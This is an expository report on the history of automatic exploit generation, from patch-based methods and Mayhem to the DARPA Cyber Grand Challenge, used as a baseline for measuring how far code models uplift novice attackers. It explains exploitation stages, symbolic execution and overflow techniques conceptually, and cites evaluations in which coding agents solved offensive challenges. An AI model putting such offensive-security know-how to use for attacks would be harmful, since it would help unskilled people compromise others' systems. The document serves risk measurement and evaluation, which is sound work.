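# Automatic exploit generation as a baseline for measuring whether code models help unskilled attackers

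## Exploits, automation and the meaning of uplift

Automatic exploit generation (AEG) uses a computer program to produce working exploits with little or no human help. An exploit is an input or small program that uses a software flaw to achieve an attacker's goal, such as running the attacker's own code on someone else's machine. People have traditionally written exploits by hand. From about 2008, researchers built programs that could do some or all of this work. In 2016, seven fully automatic systems, none of which used a language model, competed in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense.

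Language models that write code can now do much of the work of automatic exploit generation (AEG) tools, and governments and AI developers want to know how much the models help novices, meaning people without training in offensive security. Measuring that help requires a baseline, which is what the same people could achieve without the model. AEG tools came before the models, so one question is whether the older research already provides that baseline. AEG researchers also had to decide long ago when an attack counts as successful, so a second question is which of their definitions are suitable for measuring what a novice gains.

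### From flaw to completed operation

Nearly all software contains mistakes. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report from the US research institute RAND, cites estimates of 3 to 20 bugs per thousand lines of code before thorough review. A bug is a vulnerability only if it weakens security, and some vulnerabilities are useless to an attacker, for instance because no outside input can reach the faulty code. Finding a vulnerability by hand means reading source code, or the machine code of a finished program, with enough experience to notice what the programmer overlooked.

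The attacker then needs an input that reaches the flaw and makes the program fail, usually by crashing. Building one requires knowing what the program accepts, such as a file format or the order of messages in a network protocol.

Many crashes cannot be exploited. To exploit a crash, an attacker has to control which part of the program's memory changes and what goes there. Security researchers call a reliable, reusable ability of this kind a "primitive". Building one requires a detailed understanding of how a processor fetches and runs instructions, how function calls work and how a program lays out its memory. *CyberBinGym* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents (models that run commands and act on the results), includes a case in which two agents worked on the same flaw and only one completed this step. Kimi, built on a Chinese model, corrupted the program's memory but concluded that the corruption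 could not affect anything useful. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used the flaw to gain useful control of memory and retrieved the secret token that counted as success.

A working exploit uses that control to do what the attacker wants on a machine with its defences switched on. Common defences stop a program from running code stored in memory it can write to, and shuffle the locations of things in memory so that the attacker cannot predict them. An exploit that works on an unprotected copy may only crash the real target. The extra work can take even professionals a long time. Ablon and Bogart had data on 207 exploits from a private research group whose skills they judged comparable to those of government teams. The median time from finding an exploitable vulnerability to having a fully functioning exploit was 22 days, and the longest was 955.

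An exploit gets the attacker in, and Ablon and Bogart distinguish it from the implant, the software that maintains access and does the damage. Somebody also has to choose a target, deliver the exploit, find their way around an unfamiliar network, avoid detection and, if the motive is money, get paid. These skills have more to do with system administration and organised crime than with writing exploits. Ablon and Bogart thought that many operations, perhaps most, rely on vulnerabilities that are already public. An attacker who finds a published exploit for an unpatched machine can start with the operation and skip most of the earlier work.

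Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, divide exploitation into successive steps and argue that each requires different reasoning and technical skill. Their benchmark checks for 16 achievements, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code on the target. They object that many earlier tests of language models counted a crash as a successful exploit. Their benchmark ends at code execution, so it does not cover what an attacker would do afterward.

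It is unclear how much training all this requires. Nearly all the offensive-security practitioners interviewed for *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023) had taken university classes, and two or three years of ordinary IT work before entering security emerged as an advantage. But these were working professionals, so their backgrounds show a typical route into the job rather than the minimum training needed.

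### The basic techniques

Fuzzing is a low-effort way to find inputs that make a flawed program crash. A fuzzer runs the program repeatedly on generated inputs, often extreme values or random changes to a valid input, and checks for failures. The simplest form requires no knowledge of how the program works.

*Automatic Exploit Generation*, an overview article by a Carnegie Mellon University team, describes running a short fuzzing script on 1,168 programs from a standard directory of the Debian version of Linux. In about 13 minutes, the script produced 756 crashes, which the team traced to 52 distinct bugs. Only five of the 52 would let an attacker take control of the program. The team's automatic exploit generation tool, Mayhem, wrote exploits for four of those five, each in under half a minute. The team ignored operating-system defences and whether anyone would bother to attack these programs,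 so the result shows that a machine could go from crash to exploit very fast in favourable conditions.

Mayhem relies on symbolic execution, which treats a program's input as an unknown, x, and collects the conditions x must satisfy for the program to follow a given path. Suppose a program checks whether x is even and then whether x is greater than 10. Given both conditions, a solver might return 12, an input that passes both checks. AEG adds a further condition that describes in logical terms an attacker having taken over. If the solver finds a value that satisfies all the conditions, that value is an exploit.

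Automatic exploit generation is hard to scale to large programs because every branch can double the number of paths through the code. Twenty branches in a row can give about a million paths. By 2011, the Carnegie Mellon group had a system that found bugs and wrote exploits for them, but in early 2013 the group still described such tools as typically limited to programs the size of common Linux utilities.

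Shellcode is the short piece of machine code that some exploits place in a target and run. It is named for its classic job, opening a command shell where the attacker can type further instructions. Programmers usually write it in assembly language, a readable notation for the processor's instructions. Shellcode is only one component of an exploit, so even perfect shellcode is useless to someone who cannot make the target run it.

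Capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises are security contests in which competitors prove success by obtaining a hidden token, the flag, or by attacking a prepared service. The practitioners in *Understanding Hackers' Work* found that CTF skills carried over to their jobs and vice versa, though they saw the tasks as narrowly focused on a particular vulnerability. CTFs are convenient for experiments because there is rarely any doubt about whether someone has the flag. But the organisers have already done part of an attacker's work by choosing the target and making sure there is a way in.

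### Uplift as a difference

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running studies of "human uplift". Such studies measure how far access to an AI system shifts people's performance on a task relative to a counterfactual, usually with a randomised trial. For a person of skill *s* attempting a task *t*, the definition comes to this:

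**uplift(s, t) = p₁(s, t) − p₀(s, t)**

Here p₁ is the person's success rate with the model and everything else available to them, and p₀, the counterfactual baseline, is that person's success rate with everything except the model. "Everything else" might include search engines, published exploits, fuzzers and helpful friends. Researchers disagree about what belongs on the list, especially about whether older AI models do. Uplift can be zero or negative, as when a model wastes the user's time.

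The model's own success rate does not appear in the formula. The following numbers are all invented, to show how much this matters.

| Invented case | Model working alone | Person without the model | Person with the model | Uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Professional, strong model | 95% | 90% | 96% | 6 points |
| Novice who cannot operate the strong model | 95% | 2% | 4% | 2 points |
| Novice, weak model | 15% | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
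| Same novice and weak model, with an older automatic tool to hand | 15% | 35% | 40% | 5 points |

The professional gains little because they would probably have succeeded anyway. The novice with the strong model gains even less because they can't set it up, don't know what to ask for, or fail to recognise a correct answer. The weak model can rarely complete an attack by itself, but perhaps the next novice has downloaded a published exploit and is stuck on an error message that the model can explain. That small help adds 30 points. In the last row, an older tool would already have got the same person past most of these obstacles, so the model adds only 5 points. If the novice could not have got the older tool to run, though, the baseline drops back to 10% and the uplift returns to 30 points, even if the tool works well for experts.

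A novice who cannot operate the model is a realistic case, or was until recently. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed in mid-2025 expected a complete beginner with generative AI to show little uplift, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it.

### Capability, uplift and harm

A model's capability, the uplift it provides and the harm that results are different things, though people often treat the first as the second and the second as the third. Two RAND publications show the gap between capability and uplift. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 157 people that found mostly statistically insignificant uplift from 2025 models. Some of the same researchers then gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with newer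 models. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved each one in under an hour, with prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge.

Strictly, the follow-up measured capability rather than uplift, because the researchers operated the agent themselves and did not compare novices working with and without it. It is still good evidence that uplift has risen a lot, since nearly all participants in the trial had failed the harder challenges and the agent needed so little from its operator. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that these tasks are now open to anyone who can install Claude Code. Only a study of people can measure how many novices can do that and would know what to do next.

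Estimating harm from uplift requires several more quantities. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) bases its estimates on the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt causes. In simplified form, expected annual harm is the product of these four.

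Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 200 people each make two attempts a year, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. That gives 4 successful attacks. A model raises the chance to 3%, an uplift of 2 points, and the total becomes 12. If the model also makes attacking look easy enough to draw in another 800 people, the uplift per person is still 2 points, but there are 60 successful attacks. A laboratory trial with a fixed group of participants could not detect the increase in attackers, because the experimenter decides how many people take part.

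Murray and colleagues use "uplift" for several of these changes: efficacy uplift (a higher chance of success), volume uplift (more attacks) and target uplift (the ability to attack larger or better-defended victims). *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) uses it for the risk with an AI assistant deployed behind its safeguards, minus the risk that already existed. Only efficacy uplift corresponds to p₁ − p₀, and it may be the easiest of these to estimate. When nine security experts estimated the effects of AI on one attack scenario for Murray and colleagues, their answers varied much more on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage than on probabilities of success. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

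Large uplift can also produce little harm if it comes at a step that was not holding attackers back. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, give the example of phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Language models write fluent phishing emails, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year. Another organisation's phishing count fell sharply when a provider of free web domains shut down. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suspect that writing the email was not the bottleneck, though they accept that criminals may have been slow to adopt the tools. Figures from 2023 can't tell us what is happening in 2026, but they show why a high score on one step of an attack is weak evidence about damage.

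### Why the older research matters

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed judging openly released models by their "marginal risk", the extra risk they create beyond existing technology or some other reference point. They judged this risk to be low for automated vulnerability detection. They pointed out that fuzzers and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing the security of systems, had long existed, and they knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the task with open models.

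That was a reasonable reading of the models of the time, but it does not carry over easily to novices or to exploits. Fuzzers find crashes, and most of the bugs in the Debian experiment did not lead to exploits. Kapoor and colleagues also describe the existing users of automated detection tools as sophisticated attackers. A tool raises p₀ for a novice only if the novice could get it, run it on a target that matters and use its output. Whether AEG research establishes the baseline therefore depends on who operated the systems and what they attacked, as well as how many exploits the systems produced.

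The definitions of success need the same scrutiny. AEG researchers could run an exploit and see whether it worked, which is a stricter test than asking an expert whether an answer looks helpful. Other work accepted as success a crash, a machine-checkable proof that a flaw is real, or assembly code that closely matched a reference answer. All of these are easy to score, but they are different stages between finding a flaw and using it in an operation, and a novice who reaches one may still be unable to attack anything.

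## Laboratory systems that wrote exploits before language models

### Working backward from a patch

A published software patch shows attackers where the flaw was. *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, 2008) described a system that used patches to generate exploits automatically. The system compared a program with its patched version, identified the checks that the patch had added, and solved for an input that would fail one of them. Such an input will probably trigger the flaw in the old version, which lacks that check.

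In the paper's running example, a program adds 2 or 3 to a number from the user and then allocates that much memory. The number has 32 bits, so a sum that is too large wraps around to almost zero, and the program allocates far less memory than it needs. Only three of the roughly four billion possible inputs cause this. The patch adds a check that the sum is larger than the input. Given the condition that this check fails, a solver can work out one of the three inputs without guessing.

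The paper defines an exploit in terms of a safety policy, φ. This is a rule that a monitor can check while the program runs, for instance that user input must never overwrite the address a function returns to. If P is the old program and P′ the patched one, the task is to find an input x such that

**φ(P(x)) = unsafe and φ(P′(x)) = safe**

Brumley and colleagues deliberately did not specify what an attacker wants, because they could not know in advance what kind of flaw a patch had fixed. Searching for a way to run code makes no sense if the flaw can only leak files.

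The system produced an exploit for each of five Microsoft programs. Each took between about half a minute and a little over six minutes, including the comparison with the patch. One exploit read files in protected folders on a web server, one froze Windows, and three crashed the target. The researchers could also use those three to take control of the program, but only by repeating the attack until the program's memory happened to be laid out as the exploit expected. They confirmed the file leak and the freeze by hand because their monitor could not detect either.

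Errata Security's April 2008 blog post, *Automatic patch-based exploit generation*, objected that the paper's exploits were not working exploits. It argued that getting from a patch to a fully functional exploit takes many steps, and that the system automated one of them, in certain cases. The objection is fair for the three crashes but less fair for the leak and the freeze, where the input the system found was enough to carry out the attack.

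Brumley and colleagues justified their strong conclusions with the defensive planning rule that, when in doubt, defenders should assume attackers are capable. It took about 24 hours for 80% of the machines using Windows Update to check for a new patch, so the possibility of an exploit within minutes was a good reason to rethink how vendors distribute patches. In a study of uplift, though, the same assumption is incautious, because overestimating what attackers can do without a model raises p₀ and makes the model look less helpful than it is.

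Other early work aimed directly at taking control of the program. Heelan's *Greybox Automatic Exploit Generation for Heap Overflows in Language Interpreters* describes a master's thesis finished at Oxford in 2009. The thesis system used a solver to turn an input that crashed a program into one that would run the attacker's code. It covered three kinds of memory error, and its test cases included a flaw in a large, real server application. The user had to supply both the crashing input and the shellcode. Towards the end of the project, Heelan was planning to give up on full automation, because every new kind of flaw or exploit technique required more coding by hand. The planned next version would show its analysis to an exploit writer, who would decide what to try.

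### A bug predicate and an exploit predicate

Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues, in *AEG*, set themselves a harder task in 2011. They wanted a system that would start with neither a patch nor a crash, find a flaw by itself and finish with an open shell. They named it AEG, after the field. Its definition of an exploit has two parts. An input ε counts as an exploit if

**Π_bug(ε) ∧ Π_exploit(ε) = true**

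where ∧ means "and". The bug predicate, Π_bug, is true if the input takes the program down a path on which it breaks a safety rule, such as writing outside the memory set aside for a variable. The exploit predicate, Π_exploit, describes what the attacker wants to happen next. In the experiments the attacker wanted a shell, so Π_exploit required intact shellcode in memory and a processor about to run it.

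Many bugs satisfy the first predicate but can never satisfy the second. In the paper's example, a program copies 12 bytes into a space meant for 10. This is a bug, but modern compilers would round both spaces up to 16 bytes, so the copy does no damage. The exploit predicate can also be weaker or stronger depending on the goal. An attacker who only wants a crash can satisfy it by sending the processor to an invalid address. Two studies could therefore use the same formula but mean very different things by "exploit".

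The paper divides the work into six stages:

1. **Pre-Process.** A person compiles the source code twice, once into the program to be attacked and once into a form that the analysis tools can read.
2. **Src-Analysis.** The system finds the largest fixed-size block of memory in the program and allows for inputs at least 10% longer.
3. **Bug-Find.** Symbolic execution searches for a path that breaks a safety rule. The conditions along that path become Π_bug.
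4. **DBA**, short for dynamic binary analysis. The system runs the compiled program on an input that triggers the bug and records where things are in memory.
5. **Exploit-Gen.** The system uses those locations to write Π_exploit, taking the shellcode from a ready-made store, and joins it to Π_bug.
6. **Verify.** A solver looks for an input that satisfies both predicates. The system then runs the program on that input and checks whether a shell has opened. For an attack over a network, one process runs the program, another sends it the input, and a third checks for a remote shell.

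Any answer from the solver is an exploit by definition, but running it is still a useful last check because the solver reasons about a model of the program, and the model can be wrong. *Automatic Exploit Generation* reports that the same group kept finding mistakes in its own description of one small family of processor instructions for almost a year. Running the exploit shows whether it works, at least on that machine. The paper warns that an exploit for a program built with one compiler may fail on the same program built with another. Even starting a program from a different folder can shift its memory enough to make an exploit fail.

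Most of the research effort went into Bug-Find, which would otherwise have had far too many paths to explore. Suppose a program has N branches that depend on the input, then a loop that copies up to S bytes of it, then M more branches. In the worst case, ordinary symbolic execution has to explore 2^N · S · 2^M paths. The system avoids some of them by assuming something about the input before it starts, which the paper calls preconditioned symbolic execution. If it considers only inputs of the maximum length, which are the most likely to cause an overflow, the loop has a single case and the total drops to 2^N · 2^M. With a limit of 10,000 seconds per program, this assumption almost tripled the number of exploitable bugs the system found.

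### Sixteen exploits and who helped with them

The system wrote 16 exploits for 14 open-source programs. Fourteen of the exploits used flaws already listed in public advisories, and the other two used flaws that nobody had reported. The system ran on an ordinary desktop computer of the period with 4 GB of memory.

According to the paper, an exploit took 114.6 seconds on average, though the 16 times it lists average about 120 seconds. The exploit for one mail program took 21 minutes, which raised both averages well above the typical time. Half of the exploits took about 15 seconds or less. These times exclude the work people did beforehand, which for six of the exploits included giving the system information about the input.

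| What the researchers told the system about the input | Exploits | Of these, attacks over a network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 10 | 0 |
| How part of it should look | 5 | 1 |
| Nearly all of it | 1 | 1 |

For four of the ten exploits in the first row, the system searched without any assumptions. For the other six, it needed a maximum input length, which it worked out automatically from the source code. For the five in the second row, it needed a hint. The mail program, for example, reaches its faulty code only if the input contains a valid email address, so the researchers specified that the input would include an "@" sign. In the last case, a small web server, the system got stuck on where to put spaces and line breaks in a web request, so the researchers gave it an almost complete request to start from.

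These seemingly trivial hints came from people who understood why the search had stalled and knew from an advisory that there was a flaw to find. A novice whose tool runs for three hours and returns nothing can't tell whether the program is safe or the tool needs a hint such as an "@" sign.

The last column of the table matters more for real attacks. All ten exploits that needed no hint were local, meaning the attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine or control the files and settings those programs use. Both network exploits needed a hint. The two exploits for unreported flaws were also local and worked through environment variables, which are settings that a program inherits from the session that starts it. Avgerinos and colleagues conceded that most attack scenarios of this kind are "not terribly exciting", but presented the two flaws as evidence that the system could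 find new ones.

The system also had limits, which the researchers acknowledged. It needed source code, which attackers don't have for most commercial software. It handled only stack overflows and format-string flaws (in which a program mistakes a user's text for formatting instructions). The researchers did not try to defeat the two standard memory defences.

The paper doesn't give a failure rate. The researchers collected vulnerable programs from advisories and tabulated the ones that the system exploited, without saying how many others they had tried. The 16 exploits prove that the method can work, but a baseline requires the probability that it would work on the next program, which can't be calculated from them. The number of exploits is also a poor measure because one flaw can yield a great many. In a separate test, the system produced 3,265 variants for a single flaw in an hour.

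The group also tried the system at a 2010 capture-the-flag contest, where one challenge was to exploit a program without its source code. Team members used a commercial tool to reconstruct source code from the compiled program, corrected some of the tool's mistakes, and fed the result to their system, which returned an exploit in under a minute. The method worked, but experts had to get around a limitation that would have stopped a beginner.

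### Every program in Debian

The group's next system, Mayhem, did not need source code. *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code* (Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, 2012) describes how it finds bugs in compiled programs and produces an exploit that opens a shell for each bug it reports. The researchers ran Mayhem, and a successor built on it, on the programs in Debian Linux. Mayhem later competed in the Cyber Grand Challenge.

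This was a much better test than the 2011 one, because the researchers did not choose the programs. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) gives the largest totals: 37,391 programs, 2.6 million crashes, 13,875 distinct bugs and 250 exploits that would give an attacker a shell. The exploits covered about 1.8% of the bugs, or one for every 150 programs. *Enhancing Symbolic Execution with Veritesting* (Avgerinos, Rebert and colleagues, 2014) describes in more detail an earlier run that tested 33,248 programs and found 11,687 bugs. In 224 of these bugs, user input overwrote the address of the next instruction, which usually means that an attacker can take control. The researchers had confirmed shell exploits for 152 of the 224.

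Those fractions are only a rough success rate. Most bugs are not exploitable by anyone, so 1.8% does not mean that the system failed on the other 98.2%. Nobody examined all 13,875 bugs by hand to see how many a skilled person could have exploited. The small Debian experiment with 52 bugs did include such a check, and Mayhem wrote exploits for four of the five exploitable bugs. According to *Automatic Exploit Generation*, it missed the fifth because the solver could not handle one condition in the formula. A person saw that the condition was unnecessary, and once it was removed, Mayhem generated the exploit in under five seconds.

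Brumley put the cost at 28 cents per bug and $21 per exploit, and contrasted this with a hacker who had earned $145,000 for three working exploits. Brumley probably carried both costs over from the earlier run, in which finding 11,687 bugs at 28 cents each works out to about $21.50 for each of 152 exploits. The same calculation with the 2018 totals, 13,875 bugs and 250 exploits, gives less than $16 per exploit. In the 2014 paper, the 28 cents was an estimate of what Amazon would have charged, because the researchers had used their own cluster.

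In the research notes *Enhancing symbolic execution with veritesting*, Reid calls cost per bug a key but imperfect statistic for deciding whether to run such a tool, because computing prices change and methods for deciding which crashes share a cause are approximate. The bigger problem for a baseline is that the $21 covers only computer time, not the salaries of the people who spent years building the system. A novice without access to that system could not have bought an exploit for $21. The comparison with the hacker who was paid $145,000 is also uneven, because that money was for breaking into fully updated web browsers, and the group had itself described large programs of that sort as typically beyond Mayhem's reach.

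The Debian exploits may also have been of little use to an attacker. After the group reported its first 1,200 bugs in 2013, participants on a public security mailing list discussed whether the bugs should get CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for publicly known vulnerabilities. Rebert (2013), in *1.2k bug reports for Debian, some may be security*, replied for the Mayhem team that most of the bugs had no security implications and probably should not get them. Mayhem had tried input from files, the command line and a few other sources, but not from network connections. The team had not yet checked whether any of the crashing programs ran with special privileges. Mayhem also could not determine whether a program would ever open a file from a stranger. Answering that could take deep familiarity with the program, so Rebert suggested leaving it to each program's maintainers.

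Edge (2013), in *Mayhem finds 1200 bugs*, a report for the Linux news site LWN, pointed out that ordinary users run most of these programs from their own shell, so an exploit that gives them another shell gains them very little. To harm someone else, an attacker would have to trick that person into running the program on a specially prepared input.

This exposes a weakness in the shell test, which an exploit can pass without giving the attacker any new rights. One of the 2011 exploits attacked a wireless configuration tool that runs with full administrator rights, so the shell gave an ordinary user control of the whole machine. An exploit for a typical Debian utility also passes, but its shell has only the rights the user already had. A study of novices that used this test would also need to record what each exploit let the person do that they could not do before.

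### Why solvers did not reach hardened software

Stack overflows suited these systems unusually well. The stack is the part of memory where a function keeps its variables, close to the address it will return to. Input that is too long for a variable overwrites that address, so the input that causes the crash already changes what the attacker needs to control.

Overflows are harder to exploit on the heap, the area from which a program requests memory as it runs. The position of each block depends on all the earlier requests, so an attacker usually has to arrange for something valuable to lie just beyond the overflowing block. The 2011 paper called heap overflows a straightforward extension, but Heelan replied that this ignored years of experience with real heap exploits. An automatic system would have to discover how to make the program allocate and release memory in a useful order, and the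 paper did not address that. The group's later overview article listed heap overflows on modern operating systems among its difficult challenges.

Heelan argues that the solver's formula describes only the run of the program that led to the crash, so it contains no information about other inputs that might have rearranged the heap first. A faster computer or a better solver would not supply that information. Exploit generation differs here from software testing, from which it borrowed its methods, because a tester can usually derive the next test by altering the conditions of the last one.

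After a doctorate on the subject, Heelan saw the same conceptual flaw in every earlier system, including those in the Cyber Grand Challenge. They all found an input that crashed the program, then converted that input into an exploit in one step. Human exploit writers usually treat the crash as the start of a longer job and often discard most of the original input. Their finished exploit may be a small program with several stages, only some of which use the bug. Heelan also noted that, as of 2016, no researchers were working on automatic exploits for web browsers or operating-system kernels, or combining exploits with information leaks to get around the randomization of memory addresses.

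Researchers had not neglected the defences altogether, however. *Automatic Exploit Generation* describes work from 2011 by Schwartz and colleagues on "exploit hardening", which automatically rewrote an exploit for an undefended machine so that it could get past both standard defences. The method depended on a gap in how systems applied those defences, because it needed at least 20 kilobytes of program code that the operating system had left in a fixed place, which was common at the time.

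Heelan's later systems split exploit generation into stages. SHRIKE (2018) handled only heap layout. An exploit developer writes most of an exploit and marks the point where two objects have to be side by side, and SHRIKE tries many sequences of requests until it finds one that places them that way. Gollum (2019) covered more of the process, and Heelan tested it on ten flaws in the PHP and Python interpreters. It looked for exploitation primitives and in some cases built a complete exploit. It could also do the stages out of order. Because arranging the heap was the slow part, Gollum first assumed the heap was already arranged, checked whether an exploit would follow, and searched for the arrangement only if it would. Neither system dealt with shuffled memory.

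Both systems replaced the solver with methods closer to fuzzing, and both let a person take over a stage that the system could not complete. This design is sensible for a professional but probably does little for a novice, who can't finish a partial exploit or judge which stage to take over. As the tools moved towards realistic targets, they came to depend more on a skilled user.

Another gap came from the exploit predicate. The 2011 researchers counted an attack as an exploit only if the attacker took control of which instructions the program ran. That excluded data-only attacks, which change a program's data without redirecting its instructions, for example by altering the record of whether a user is an administrator. It also excluded plain leaks, so the 2008 exploit that read protected files would have failed the 2011 test. According to the overview article, different users would want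 different definitions. An intelligence agency might count a leak as an exploit, and a safety board might count the failure of a critical service. A study that counted only shells would record a failure for a novice who obtained a file of passwords, even though that person may not need a shell.

### The claim about untrained attackers

In the introduction to their 2011 paper, Avgerinos and colleagues wrote that it had seemed relatively difficult for untrained attackers to find new vulnerabilities and write exploits for them. They continued, "Our research shows this assumption is unfounded."

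The experiments do not show this, because the claim is about how well the tool would work for other people, and no untrained person took part. The researchers built the system, chose and compiled the programs, ran the tool and supplied the hints, so they measured only how well it worked for its inventors.

There is still a reasonable case for the claim. The system ran from a single command on an ordinary computer, and ten of its exploits needed no hint, including the two for unreported flaws. Once experts have put their knowledge into a program, anyone with a copy can use the program without having that knowledge. The system could also start from somebody else's work. According to the paper, an attacker who had an input that crashed a program but could not turn it into an exploit could give that input to the tool. Fuzzing produces such inputs easily. Published exploits often need modification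 to work on a new machine, and a person who could not modify one might have been able to generate a new exploit instead. Mayhem then removed the need for source code, and by 2013 it had found unreported flaws in some media and network programs that outsiders could plausibly attack. With a working copy of such a system and some patience, a beginner might well have produced an exploit for an obscure Linux program on an unprotected machine.

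The first difficulty was getting a working copy of Mayhem, which was closed-source. Edge complained in 2013 that even the developers whose programs Mayhem had tested could not run it.

Heelan, who had built a similar system, disputed the claim. The 2011 system did not work on the flaws that mattered in practice. Heelan thought that useful results there would take at least two more years of development, and that the product would still only assist a skilled exploit writer, not replace one. Untrained people also did not need the system for the easy flaws in the paper. Heelan had seen students in the most basic class at Immunity, a security company, write exploits of the same quality within a couple of days, although some had never used a debugger, the standard tool for looking inside a running program. Installing the automatic system and fixing its problems would have taken about as much training.

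The story about the class is an instructor's recollection and includes no numbers. The students had a teacher beside them, and people who sign up for a course in exploit writing are not typical novices. But the story is the only evidence in this exchange about beginners, and it suggests that a short course did more than any automatic tool to set the baseline for simple, unprotected flaws. Testing this would have required giving the tool to one group of beginners and a tutorial to another, then comparing how many in each opened a shell. Neither the 2011 paper nor the Debian studies included such a comparison.

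## Competitions between automatic systems

The laboratory groups' results are hard to compare because the groups tested their systems on different programs and defined success differently. The Cyber Grand Challenge tested seven systems on the same programs under the same rules. DARPA's page about the contest, *Cyber Grand Challenge*, describes its defensive goal as creating automatic systems that could reason about flaws, write patches and deploy them on a network in real time. Entrants built cyber reasoning systems, which find vulnerabilities, prove that they are real and patch them without human help.

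### Programs made for machines

Programs use system calls to ask the operating system for services such as opening a file, and a symbolic execution tool needs a model of every call a program might make. Linux has more than 300, so DARPA created DECREE, a simplified operating system with only seven. These end the program, send data, receive data, wait for data, request memory, release memory and supply random numbers. Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018) describe the system that finished third in *Mechanical Phish* and credit DECREE with sparing teams a lot of tedious engineering. The competition programs were also easier to analyse than commercial software because they needed no outside libraries and most were small compared with a word processor or a browser.

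More than 100 teams showed interest, so DARPA held a qualifier in June 2015. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018) gives the designers' account of it. Each system received 131 unfamiliar programs with planted flaws and had 24 hours to work on them. For each program, it could submit a repaired version and a proof of vulnerability, which is an input that demonstrates a flaw in a way a machine can check. In the qualifier, an input that crashed the original program was enough.

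The seven best systems competed in the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. According to the official archive, Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, the final lasted 96 rounds and just over nine hours. Each system defended its own copies of the programs and attacked the copies belonging to the other six. It could also download its opponents' repaired programs and search them for remaining flaws. The teams could not intervene.

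### How the score worked

For each program, the organisers multiplied three numbers:

**score = availability × security × evaluation**

They then added up the results for all programs and, in the final, for all rounds.

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and measured whether a repaired program still worked. Without this term, a team could have achieved perfect security with a program that did nothing. The organisers ran automatic tests on each repaired program and compared its speed, memory use and size with the original's. Lost functions and overhead could each lower the score, but only the worse of the two counted. In the qualifier, an overhead of up to 10% carried no penalty, and an overhead of 100% reduced the score to zero.

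In the qualifier, the security score was 0 if the repaired program blocked none of the organisers' own attacks, and 2 if it blocked all of them and all the other teams' attacks. In the final, the organisers stopped using their attacks. A team's security score for a round was 2 if no opponent successfully attacked its copy of the program, and 1 if any did.

The evaluation score depended on proofs of vulnerability. In the qualifier, it was 2 with a working proof and 1 without. In the final, it was 1 plus the fraction of opponents the team had successfully attacked, so a team that succeeded against three of its six opponents received an evaluation score of 1.5.

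Price and colleagues work through some simple strategies. Their example assumes that any repairs are perfect and that the final has only two teams, one of which does nothing.

| Strategy | Score in the qualifier | Score in the final, against one idle opponent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced attack and defence | 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Defence only | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Attack only | 1 × 0 × 2 = 0 | 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 |
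| Nothing at all | 1 × 0 × 1 = 0 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 |

Attack alone scored nothing in the qualifier because an unrepaired program had a security score of zero, and security was multiplied by the other two terms. In the final, security could not fall below 1, so attack alone could earn full marks if the opponent was idle. An opponent that found the attack in its network traffic and sent it back would have cut the attacker's security to 1 and its score to 2.

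Because of the multiplication, a team's rank was a poor guide to how well its system attacked. Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) reports that the company's system found vulnerabilities in 65 of the 131 programs but came ninth and missed the final. Mechanical Phish, whose builders had started serious work about two and a half weeks before the qualifying round, crashed only 42 and qualified.

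### Stand-ins for code execution and theft

A crash was no longer enough in the final, which accepted two kinds of proof.

The first was a controlled crash. The attacking system and the referee agreed on two values in advance. The system then had to crash the target with one value in the instruction pointer, which holds the address of the next instruction, and the other in a second register, one of the processor's small storage slots. An accidental crash would almost never produce both values, so a system that passed had control over the program. Price and colleagues intended this as a proxy for running the attacker's code on a remote machine.

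The second was a disclosure of secret memory. Every program had a "magic page", a block of memory at a fixed address, which held random data that changed each time the program started. As a proxy for stealing secrets, the attacking system had to obtain any four consecutive bytes of the page.

Together they are a better definition of success than a crash. In one respect they also improve on the 2011 exploit predicate, which excluded leaks. Both are easy for a machine to check, but they leave out much of what an attacker has to do.

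A controlled crash proves that the attacker could redirect the program, without requiring the attacker to do anything useful with that ability. None of DECREE's seven system calls opens a file or starts another program, so an attacker could do little there, and the shell test from the laboratory studies could not have worked. The target was also easier to take over than a modern computer. In the example Shoshitaishvili and colleagues give, the exploit places shellcode in a variable on the stack and jumps to its known address, which the two standard memory defences are designed to prevent.

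The theft proof did not require a search for something worth stealing, since the secret was always in the same place. Neither proof covers a data-only attack that gives the attacker administrator rights. As in other CTF contests, the organisers supplied the targets and the connections to them.

### Twenty programs out of 82

The seven systems proved vulnerabilities in 20 of the final's 82 challenge sets, each a program or a small group of programs. Another paper gives the total as 87, but the organisers and the Mechanical Phish team both give 82.

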